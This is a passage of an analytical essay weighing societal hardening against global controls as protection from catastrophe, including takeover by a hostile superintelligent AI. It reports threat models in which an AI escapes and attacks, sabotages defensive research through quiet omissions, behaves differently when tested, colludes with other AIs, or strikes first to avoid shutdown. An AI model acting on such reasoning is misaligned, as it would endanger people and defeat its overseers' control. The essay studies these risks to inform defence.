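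However, imperfect defences will deter an AI only if it has enough to lose. Suppose a successful attack would give an AI everything it wants and a failed one would give it nothing. An AI that already runs much of the economy might expect to get 80 per cent of what it wants by waiting, so it should attack only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month might get only 5 per cent by waiting, so a 6 per cent chance would be enough to justify attacking. Defences that cut the chance of success from 95 to 60 per cent would deter the first AI but not the second.

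Otto Barten and Sammy Martin take the second case seriously in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*. In what they call a "blitz", an AI in or just out of the laboratory attacks with whatever is available, such as known pathogens, blackmail and hacks of power and banking systems. This AI would be weaker than Consensus-1, so the same defences might well defeat it even though they didn't deter it.

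An attack that partly fails also has to leave the attacker worse off. If a million people survive but can't retaliate, Consensus-1 can kill them later.

### What Buterin's defences depend on

Buterin gives three preconditions for protecting more than a small community of enthusiasts. One is local control of physical security. Police, disease monitoring and drone defence have to answer to many separate authorities, human or AI, that Consensus-1 doesn't control. He thinks governments might meet this precondition by choosing open-source systems developed locally, or might fail to meet it by all depending on one supplier.

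Kokotajlo accepts that local control could prevent a sudden, total victory, but says it wouldn't win the war. Even if France's power grid withstood superintelligent hacking, France would still face an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden suggested that the United States might buy its military AI from several companies, so that no single AI commanded all its forces.

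Another precondition is that Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences and switch them off at once. Buterin expects software security to favour defence eventually, at least for systems that keep people alive, and he wants factories to make critical chips in ways that outsiders can verify. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't write code without serious flaws, he argues, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario supposes. This is a good argument that secure code is possible, but in the scenario those copies are the attacker and have no reason to secure anyone else's code.

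The remaining precondition is that the AI doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to build defences. To prevent this, Buterin suggests a less centralised internet and personal AIs that run on their users' devices and are loyal to them. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have an adviser that was only slightly less capable. A simple forerunner is an app in Taiwan that scans messages on the user's phone for suspicious links and rumours. Buterin admits that getting everyone to adopt such tools quickly would be very hard, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the key decisions.

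Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting superintelligence development, replied to such hopes by asking where he could find an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. If defensive AI naturally stays ahead, somebody should have built one before the problem appeared. The example is good evidence against such hopes, although people would presumably work faster on defences if they believed their lives were at stake.

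### The case that hardening would almost surely fail

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells the story of an escaped AI called Sable. An online supplement to the book, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, considers whether extra years of preparation would change the ending.

If American DNA suppliers screened orders and refused dangerous ones, a laboratory elsewhere might still accept them for a high enough price. Screening against a list of known viruses would miss new ones, and a clever AI might fool a more sophisticated check. Computer security has similar problems. Simple AIs could fix many superficial flaws, but American regulators have struggled even to stop foreign spies from listening to officials' phone calls. An AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous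 itself.

These examples illustrate a general argument that any channel through which a superintelligence can do good is also one through which it can do harm. If people locked down the DNA laboratories, the AI could start a religion, or buy robots and build a secret laboratory. Most likely it would use some method that nobody had foreseen. According to the supplement, hardening the world against even the foreseeable attacks would be the hardest thing humanity had ever done, and would probably fail. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence is before it exists.

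People can't make a useful superintelligence completely safe by restricting how it acts. The argument about channels establishes this, but it doesn't show how much harm each channel allows. An AI that can only suggest drugs for human chemists to test could still hurt people, though probably much more slowly than one that runs the factories.

Unforeseen methods are harder to dismiss. Abram Demski, another reader of Kokotajlo's post, objected to Buterin that defeating each weapon in the scenario achieves little, because a real superintelligence would probably choose a better one. That is plausible, but it leaves open how large the AI's advantage would be. Kokotajlo now imagines something more like a messy war than the clean victory in *AI 2027*. He still expects humanity to lose, because the AI would be the better strategist and also be in a stronger position. Hardening might improve humanity's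 position, though it can't make people better strategists than the AI.

### How far ahead is the attacker?

Kokotajlo grants that a friendly AI and a rival company could defeat any particular method of attack by preparing carefully, but he worries that they would be too far behind. He thinks a six-month lag is probably too long. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, replied that six months seems fine when new physical infrastructure takes years to build.

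Which of them is right depends partly on how fast AI is improving. If AIs did the research and it went ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. That advantage would be greatest in hacking and persuasion, where better ideas can be used immediately, and smaller for weapons that need new factories.

The larger the lead, therefore, the weaker Buterin's case and the stronger that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Buterin largely agrees, saying that defence is unrealistic precisely in worlds where one developer gets very far ahead. This is why he opposes blanket hostility to open models and worries about American laboratories racing to beat China. Kokotajlo agrees about open models, and would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects making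 an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

### Defenders who obey the law

Even a powerful, trustworthy AI might fail to protect the world from a hostile AI of equal ability. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that this could happen in many scenarios, because attacking is often easier than defending and people may not trust their own AIs enough to give them the resources and freedom they need. A well-behaved AI also obeys laws that a hostile one can ignore. Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or resilience would solve the problem. The remedies he thinks might work are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building dangerous AIs, or handing defence to a friendly AI that people could no longer correct.

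Barten and Martin work through the legal problem. An escaped AI can steal money, break into computers to copy itself and blackmail people. A defending AI can't, and what it may do depends on who runs it:

- A private security firm's AI could protect its clients' computers but do little elsewhere.
- A police AI could act only within its own territory, and only after a crime. If an attacker could take power entirely by legal persuasion, the police AI would never have grounds to stop it.
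- An army's or secret service's AI could act abroad, but the other country might treat that as an act of war.
- An AI that had taken over the functions of a government would have the most freedom, but people would need to trust it with the whole country.

The attacking AI's owner may also refuse to let defenders shut it down, perhaps because they want it to take over. The law does help defenders in some ways, since they can openly hire people, raise money and work with governments. Parliaments could also give defending AIs more powers, but Barten and Martin warn that those powers might threaten people.

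Barten and Martin then estimate the balance between attack and defence in six fields. They call the ratings speculative, so the last column may be the most useful.

| Field | Balance in 2025 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Whether detection outpaces the design of new pathogens; whether people would accept vaccines that spread by themselves |
| Computer security | Moderately favours attack | Whether proofs of correctness work for large systems, and how fast owners adopt them |
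| Persuasion of the public | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Whether true claims tend to win |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Whether an AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical security | Depends on the case | Speed of sensors and response; new weapons |
| Control of economic resources | Uncertain | How much of the economy an AI needs for a takeover |

The unusual defence in the last row is to have trustworthy AIs do so much of the economy's work that few resources are left for a hostile AI. Barten and Martin doubt this would be enough, because a hostile AI can also get resources through crime, and a takeover may not need much money.

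They favour several imperfect layers of defence, but their "single domain theorem" is that the whole defence fails if the attacker wins in one field and victory there is sufficient for a takeover. This is true by definition. It is uncertain whether victory in any one field would be sufficient, though they find that plausible for biology. Bengio and colleagues add that work on defensive AI may also speed up the development of attacks.

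If law and distrust tightly restrict the defending AIs, Buterin's argument depends on their having far more resources than the attacker. Byrnes's objection becomes much weaker if governments can authorise quick action without losing control of the AI, though attack would still have an advantage over defence.

### Can people trust the defending AIs?

All of this assumes that the defending AIs' goal is to protect people, which current tests can't guarantee. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AIs can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Generous and colleagues add that developers train AIs on published methods for catching misbehaviour. They compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans.

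A hostile AI could also sabotage defensive research. Kokotajlo imagines it running many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Davidson proposed asking the AI for its 50 most promising defences and separately asking human experts for theirs. A great idea that the experts had and the AI missed would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo replied that a few employees might become suspicious but would struggle to convince the rest, since an omission can also look like an honest difference in priorities. Davidson's check seems worth doing, but it can't reveal an omission that no human expert would notice.

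Using several AIs helps only if they don't all fail together. Suppose five companies each have an even chance of building a trustworthy AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent if their results are independent, but only 50 per cent if they all use the same method and so succeed or fail together. Demski thinks companies do use similar methods and data. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly concludes that identical AI monitors for financial crashes share the weakness they are supposed to watch for. Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, also argues against relying on one kind of AI everywhere.

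Several hostile AIs might also cooperate. Finnveden thinks they could overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson answered that any one of them could betray the others for a reward, and that people can use courts and contracts to make their promises credible. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, objected that people couldn't enforce such a deal or check that the AI was keeping it. Finnveden likes the idea of offering deals but doubts people would offer enough, even if that could prevent a takeover.

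Buterin's "second-strongest AI" becomes a real defender if people can build at least one capable AI they can trust, and can tell which one it is. Otherwise, adding more AIs may only strengthen the attacker.

### How much time is there before the attack?

Buterin says his arguments get stronger the later superintelligence arrives, and Kokotajlo agrees. In 2026 Kokotajlo brought forward his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A defence that takes 48 months to build would be ready at the end of 2030 if work started in December 2026. Military systems can take much longer. Generous and colleagues cite a new American missile submarine that shipyards began building in 2020 and plan to finish in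 2031.

Buterin answers that AI will speed up construction too. His argument works only if AIs can transform construction well before one of them is ready to attack. If both happen in the same few months, most of the filters and secure chips will not yet have been delivered.

Extra time to prepare is also less useful if the attacker is already at work inside the defences. Each year of ordinary hardening helps against a blitz by a weak AI, which would use many of the same openings as a human criminal. But if an AI spends those years gaining trust and control of factories, people benefit only from the defences it can't influence.

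Rendall and colleagues also warn that people and an AI could both have a reason to strike first, even if they would prefer to cooperate. People might fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI might expect them to shut it down. A strong defence should reduce people's fear, but a half-built one could encourage the AI to attack before they finished it.

A long warning therefore favours Buterin's position, particularly if people keep AIs they don't trust away from the work, while a short one favours that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's essay, thought such defences would work against AIs of roughly human ability but not against a true superintelligence, and might make the world safer for months or years.

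### Does the attacker need people?

AIs need power stations, mines and chip factories, which people still operate and repair. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human had died. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that AIs that killed everyone before reaching this stage would destroy themselves too. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people.

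Forecasts of when AI could become self-sufficient vary widely. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years. He expects at least another decade between a good prototype of a humanoid robot and enough cheap, repairable ones to replace people. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory also exists only in its workers' heads. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to create a robot economy in months, partly by converting car factories, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him.

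Buterin's argument is much stronger if AIs depend on people for decades. A plague that killed most workers would eventually shut down the attacking AI's own computers, so the AI would have a strong reason not to release it. But the AI could still seize power. Cotra is particularly concerned about the point at which an AI needs only a few thousand people, because it might find or coerce that many. It could also use the best filters and vaccines to protect its own workers while everyone else fell ill.

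If AIs become self-sufficient soon, people lose that protection, though killing everyone would still be difficult. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how he and his colleagues at RAND tried to work out how an AI could do it. They concluded that detonating all the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. But a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet too hot for people.

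Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in control of the world would have no need to hurry. This is a serious problem for any defence based on shelters, because survivors can wait out a plague but not an AI that keeps its factories running for centuries. Filters and stored food could give them time, but they would have to destroy the AI's factories or power supply to end the threat.

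## Can hardening replace global controls?

Few people who want to harden society would rely on hardening alone. Buterin supports a treaty on advanced computer hardware, and Esvelt's plan for pandemics begins with controls. Few supporters of controls object to air filters. The two groups disagree about how much each approach has to contribute, which depends on how many people could attack and how good the defences are.

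### Three factors

Suppose every actor able to cause a catastrophe, whether a person, a group or a state, is equally likely to attempt one in a given year, and every attempt is equally likely to get past the defences. The expected number of catastrophes a year is then

capable actors × chance of an attempt × chance of passing the defences.

If 1,000 actors are capable of an attack, each has a 1 per cent chance of attempting one in a given year, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected rate is 0.1 catastrophes a year, or one a decade on average. With 10 actors, the rate is 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. Nonproliferation reduces the number of capable actors, policing and deterrence reduce the chance that each one attempts an attack, and hardening reduces the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe.

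| Situation | Capable actors | Chance of an attempt each year | Chance of passing the defences | Catastrophes a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 63% |
| Strict controls | 10 | 1% | 1% | 0.001 | 1% |
| Far better defences | 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001 | 1% |
| Some of each | 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1% |
| Anyone can do it | 8 billion | One in a million | 1% | 80 | Almost 100% |

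The mixed approach is probably the easiest way to reach 0.001, because the first tenfold improvement in controls or defences is usually easier than the second. Making defences ten times better also lets ten times as many people have the technology at the same risk, so hardening can allow looser controls even where it can't replace them.

The last row uses Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual and the assumption that each of these 8,000 people tries once a year. To reduce the risk to 0.001, defences would have to stop all but one attempt in eight million. Strong encryption does better than that against someone guessing keys, but missile interceptors, vaccines and software patches are far less reliable.

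The table treats attempts as independent, but against some defences they aren't. If clean air kept the reproduction number of every likely virus below 1, the hundredth attempt would fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose a defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping everything and a 1 per cent chance of stopping nothing. If 1,000 actors make ten attempts a year between them, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the attempts were independent.

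Hardening alone could therefore be enough against a moderately contagious virus, even if thousands of people could make one. It could also be enough against a weapon so difficult to make that few people ever have it. It could not protect cities from nuclear bombs that anyone could build, and it probably could not protect farms and forests from mirror bacteria.

The model also assumes that controls remove a random sample of actors. But the ten left would probably be states or large companies, which are less likely to attack than a cult but much better at getting past defences. If each still had a 1 per cent chance of attacking each year and half their attempts succeeded, they would cause 0.05 catastrophes a year, so removing 990 of the 1,000 actors would only halve the risk.

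### Watching everyone

Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing within states and much stronger global governance. Restricting materials helps against some threats, but the next black ball might need only materials that are already widely available, like the glass and batteries in his "easy nukes" thought experiment.

Bostrom sketches a possible version of such policing, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag round the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer through the tag or send police or a drone. The system would blur intimate body parts, and software and people would watch the officers for abuse.

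Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. He assumes that figure and doesn't estimate what the system would actually cost. For 8.2 billion people, $140 each comes to about $1.15 trillion a year, nearly as much as the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for 20 years of Golden Dome. Bostrom thinks savings on ordinary crime could plausibly cover the cost of monitoring.

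False alarms could be a bigger problem than money. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year, it would flag eight million innocent people along with the 8,000 dangerous ones. Officers could clear most of them quickly. But Bostrom expects that after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners for 8,000 plotters.

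Policing on its own would have to be as reliable as defence on its own. With 8,000 plots a year and no other protection, the police could miss only one in eight million if catastrophes were to be kept to one every 1,000 years. If the police missed one plot in a thousand and defences failed to stop one in a thousand of those, the world could expect a catastrophe about every 125 years. Even a world with total surveillance would therefore have good reason to harden its cities.

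### Keeping the technology to a few

A less intrusive approach is to monitor equipment instead of people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare advanced AI chips to uranium. They want governments to monitor shipments, track who has the chips and use built-in hardware features to report where the chips are. AI companies would guard their models against theft and block dangerous requests.

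These measures are aimed at terrorists. To restrain rival superpowers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage. If one state tried to use AI to gain control over the others, its rivals would disrupt the project, perhaps by hacking it or, in extreme cases, by attacking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists.

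The essay against d/acc accepts a much greater concentration of power, with the most dangerous AI in the hands of the American and Chinese governments. Other people could still use AI for purposes such as developing medicines, on systems that the authorities had made safe and could monitor. The essay argues that most people might live very well even if a handful of officials and executives controlled nearly everything, because superintelligence would make goods so cheap that a few generous rulers could provide for everybody. Those rulers could protect themselves from less generous ones by threatening terrible retaliation, as North Korea does with the United States.

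North Korea is an awkward example, because its nuclear weapons protect its government and have done little for its people, who are poor and can't vote that government out. Cheap goods would make it easier for rulers to be generous, but nobody could require them to be. The essay's preferred outcome is to secure everyone's rights before superintelligence arrives, but it presents the monopoly as more likely. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that relying on one dominant AI removes the countermeasures people would need if it turned out to have the wrong goals.

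### Do controls pass the same tests?

Critics of hardening ask whether it would be ready in time, what would get past it and whether it covers everything. Global controls can fail in the same ways, and often have. Countries began detailed talks on a chemical weapons ban in 1980, but the treaty did not take effect until 1997, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile only in 2023.

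Bostrom expects a system like the Panopticon to take many years to build. In a bad case, the world might have only hours or days between learning of a danger and needing the system. This could happen if a popular blogger explained how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it switched off. He concedes that this would make tyranny easier for whoever took power next, and suggests a design that works only when several independent parties agree.

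Global controls can also be evaded. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its programme. Since the 1980s only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have officially kept the smallpox virus. But in 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Guarding the last samples of a virus is less useful once laboratories can build that virus themselves.

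Worldwide coverage may be the hardest requirement for global controls to meet. For a pathogen that could kill billions, Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary controls. If each of the United Nations' 193 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of enforcing the rules properly, the chance that all of them did would be about 14 per cent. An attacker would still have to find a lax country and work there. Hardening depends less on every country taking part, because it protects a country even if its neighbours do nothing.

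The controller can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it turned out not to have. A world authority might make the same mistake with nobody strong enough to object. Bostrom also warns that a harmful ideology or special interest could capture a world government and never allow the experiments that might reveal a better way to live. If a controlling power had a 0.005 chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, that would be five times the 0.001 risk of catastrophe that strict controls leave in the model. Which danger matters more depends on how bad such a tyranny would be.

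Imperfect controls can still do a lot of good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group ever has. But making a bomb requires large, expensive plants that inspectors have a fair chance of finding. A technology that keeps getting cheaper would be much harder to control.

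### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. The main techniques are well known, and rival states can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open models and possibly paid access to closed ones. It might then control what researchers could publish. Each powerful digital technology that followed AI would bring demands for similar powers. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of strict controls to say where they would stop.

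They give two American examples of overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The government also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. The second case is especially relevant to hardening because encryption is a defence.

Their other objection is that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to train AI, a system built on tracking chips could fail suddenly, and a society that had neglected its defences would suffer more. Toner also considers indefinite nonproliferation the wrong goal, and sees an advantage in building defences instead, because many people can work on them. A city or a start-up, for example, can improve its own defences without waiting for a treaty.

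The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend some biological controls, including screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. Toner's list includes DNA screening too. All three object much less to controls on a weapon's ingredients, which affect fewer people, than to controls on AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that for years before the latest AI, programs were far better than people at finding software flaws, and defenders benefited from free access to these programs. That is decent evidence that openness can help defence. But people generally still had to turn those flaws into working attacks, and AI can now do that too. The precedent is less reassuring after the rise in attacks in autumn 2026.

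Resilience is harder to organise than restrictions. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but to protect thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies, Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate and each organisation has to do its part. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this, and argue that it should get better. They may be right, but until it does, enforcing a second-best control could protect people more than a resilience plan that nobody carries out.

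The case for resilience also mostly concerns human attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, calls the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. It argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. Toner takes the danger more seriously and is much less confident that adaptation would help against an AI that tried to take over.

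Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo doesn't become a goal in itself.

### Catching attackers without a world police force

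Policing can work without a single authority that watches everybody. In 2007 the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described "covert adversaries", who cheat only if they are likely enough to get away with it. Suppose an attacker gains G if not caught and loses L if caught. An attack is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below G / (G + L). If L is four times G, a 20 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to deter the attacker.

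Large plots are also hard to keep secret. If each participant independently has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away, a plot with ten participants has a 40 per cent chance of exposure and one with fifty has a 92 per cent chance. Governments can raise these chances without a common enforcer by protecting whistleblowers, sharing intelligence and agreeing on sanctions in advance. Each country can then help to enforce a treaty, and an attacker can't escape enforcement by capturing a single agency.

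This approach works best against states and companies, which have large staffs and a lot to lose. It works badly against a lone attacker, who has no accomplices to betray the plan. Someone in the apocalyptic residual may not care about being caught, in which case L is zero and only guaranteed detection would make the attack pointless. AI could make the problem worse by doing the work of accomplices, so a plot that once needed fifty people might need only two.

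### Controls that buy time

A control can be temporary if society builds defences while it is in force. It is also much easier to enforce if it covers only one technology with few legitimate uses. A ban on mirror bacteria, for instance, would hinder little research and affect only a few well-equipped laboratories. If filters and vaccines made ordinary pathogens much less dangerous, governments could reserve their strictest rules for threats like mirror bacteria.

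Such a ban on AI would sacrifice far too many useful applications, so Buterin would limit the hardware by treaty instead. In *My response to AI 2027*, he calls this probably the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI. A few companies make nearly all the leading chips, so inspectors would have relatively few places to watch. Some of the technology for building secure chips would also help them verify compliance. Buterin worries most that armed forces will demand an exemption. He considers them and those close to them the main source of danger, so a treaty that restrained everyone else could increase the risk.

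Amodei (2026) proposes slowing AI development instead of setting a fixed limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but calls for a law to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Regulators could also block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei doesn't say what those levels should be.

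The law would cover only frontier AI companies, which makes it far easier to enforce than a rule about what anyone may run at home. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed training its next model by six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of models follow once AI starts to improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days in total. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months, or less if companies made good progress with older models in the meantime.

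In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make AI trustworthy. The longer waits might provide that year. But if a defence takes 48 months to build, they would cover at most about 18 of those months, so work on hardening would have to begin well before the waits do.

If only the leading companies wait, the developers of open models can catch up. Suppose open models are five months behind and the leaders delay by three months. The public still gets the dangerous ability on the same date, through open models, but defenders with early access to the leaders' models have two months to prepare instead of five. Open models would slow down too if their developers depended on copying the leaders. Otherwise, a delay helps hardening only if the developers of open models, many of them Chinese, also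 wait.

Agreement with China looks difficult. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call to slow down and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei does insist that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he supports restricting its chip supply, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His November essay welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be useful but would fall far short of a shared limit.

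The law could also be weak at home. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write rules that a determined company couldn't game. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a ban would do more than a 90-day wait if every country enforced it, but if one didn't, the most dangerous AI would probably appear there.

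### Who pays in poor countries?

Low-income countries spend roughly $40 per person a year on health care. The $25 respirator that looked cheap for Americans would take more than half of that. Supplying one to each of the roughly 700 million people in those countries would cost about $17.5 billion, twice the price of equipping the United States. Rich countries could afford this, and it would be in their own interest because an outbreak anywhere can reach them.

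Donors can each hope that the others will pay, and so far they have paid much less than experts recommend. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund began work that year with about $1.4 billion in pledges.

Defences also have to suit local conditions. Lamps and powered filters need electricity, which about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa lack. Buildings with open windows in warm countries often have good ventilation already, though. Many people use phones too old to receive software updates.

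Rich countries could offer aid in exchange for controls. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty offers help with civil nuclear power to states that give up the bomb, and a similar bargain could offer disease laboratories and respirators to countries that screen DNA orders. But withholding this protection from countries that refused would be unwise, because an outbreak there would threaten everybody else.

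### Defences that alarm a rival

Aid is less welcome when a rival suspects that the defences will make an attack easier. Hendrycks and colleagues count missile defence as a possible "superweapon" if it could remove an enemy's ability to strike back. They warn that rivals might act before such a weapon was ready. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

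In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem by limiting defence. They signed a treaty that allowed each country to build missile defences at no more than two sites, and two years later they reduced that to one. Each side could then be fairly sure that its missiles would get through, so it had less reason to build more of them. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

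AI could create a similar conflict. If peace depends on each superpower being able to sabotage the other's AI projects, a well-protected data centre looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to secure their models against terrorists, and some of that security would keep out a rival's saboteurs. They recommend more openness about data centres, which may reassure a rival but could help a thief.

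Countries can avoid much of this by choosing defences that are of little use to an attacker, or by sharing them. Cleaning the air in schools, for example, threatens nobody. A secret stock of vaccine against one rare virus might worry other countries, which would wonder what it was for, but publishing the design and offering doses abroad would remove most of the suspicion. A missile shield is much harder to share. When Reagan offered to share his with the Soviet Union in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share dairy equipment.
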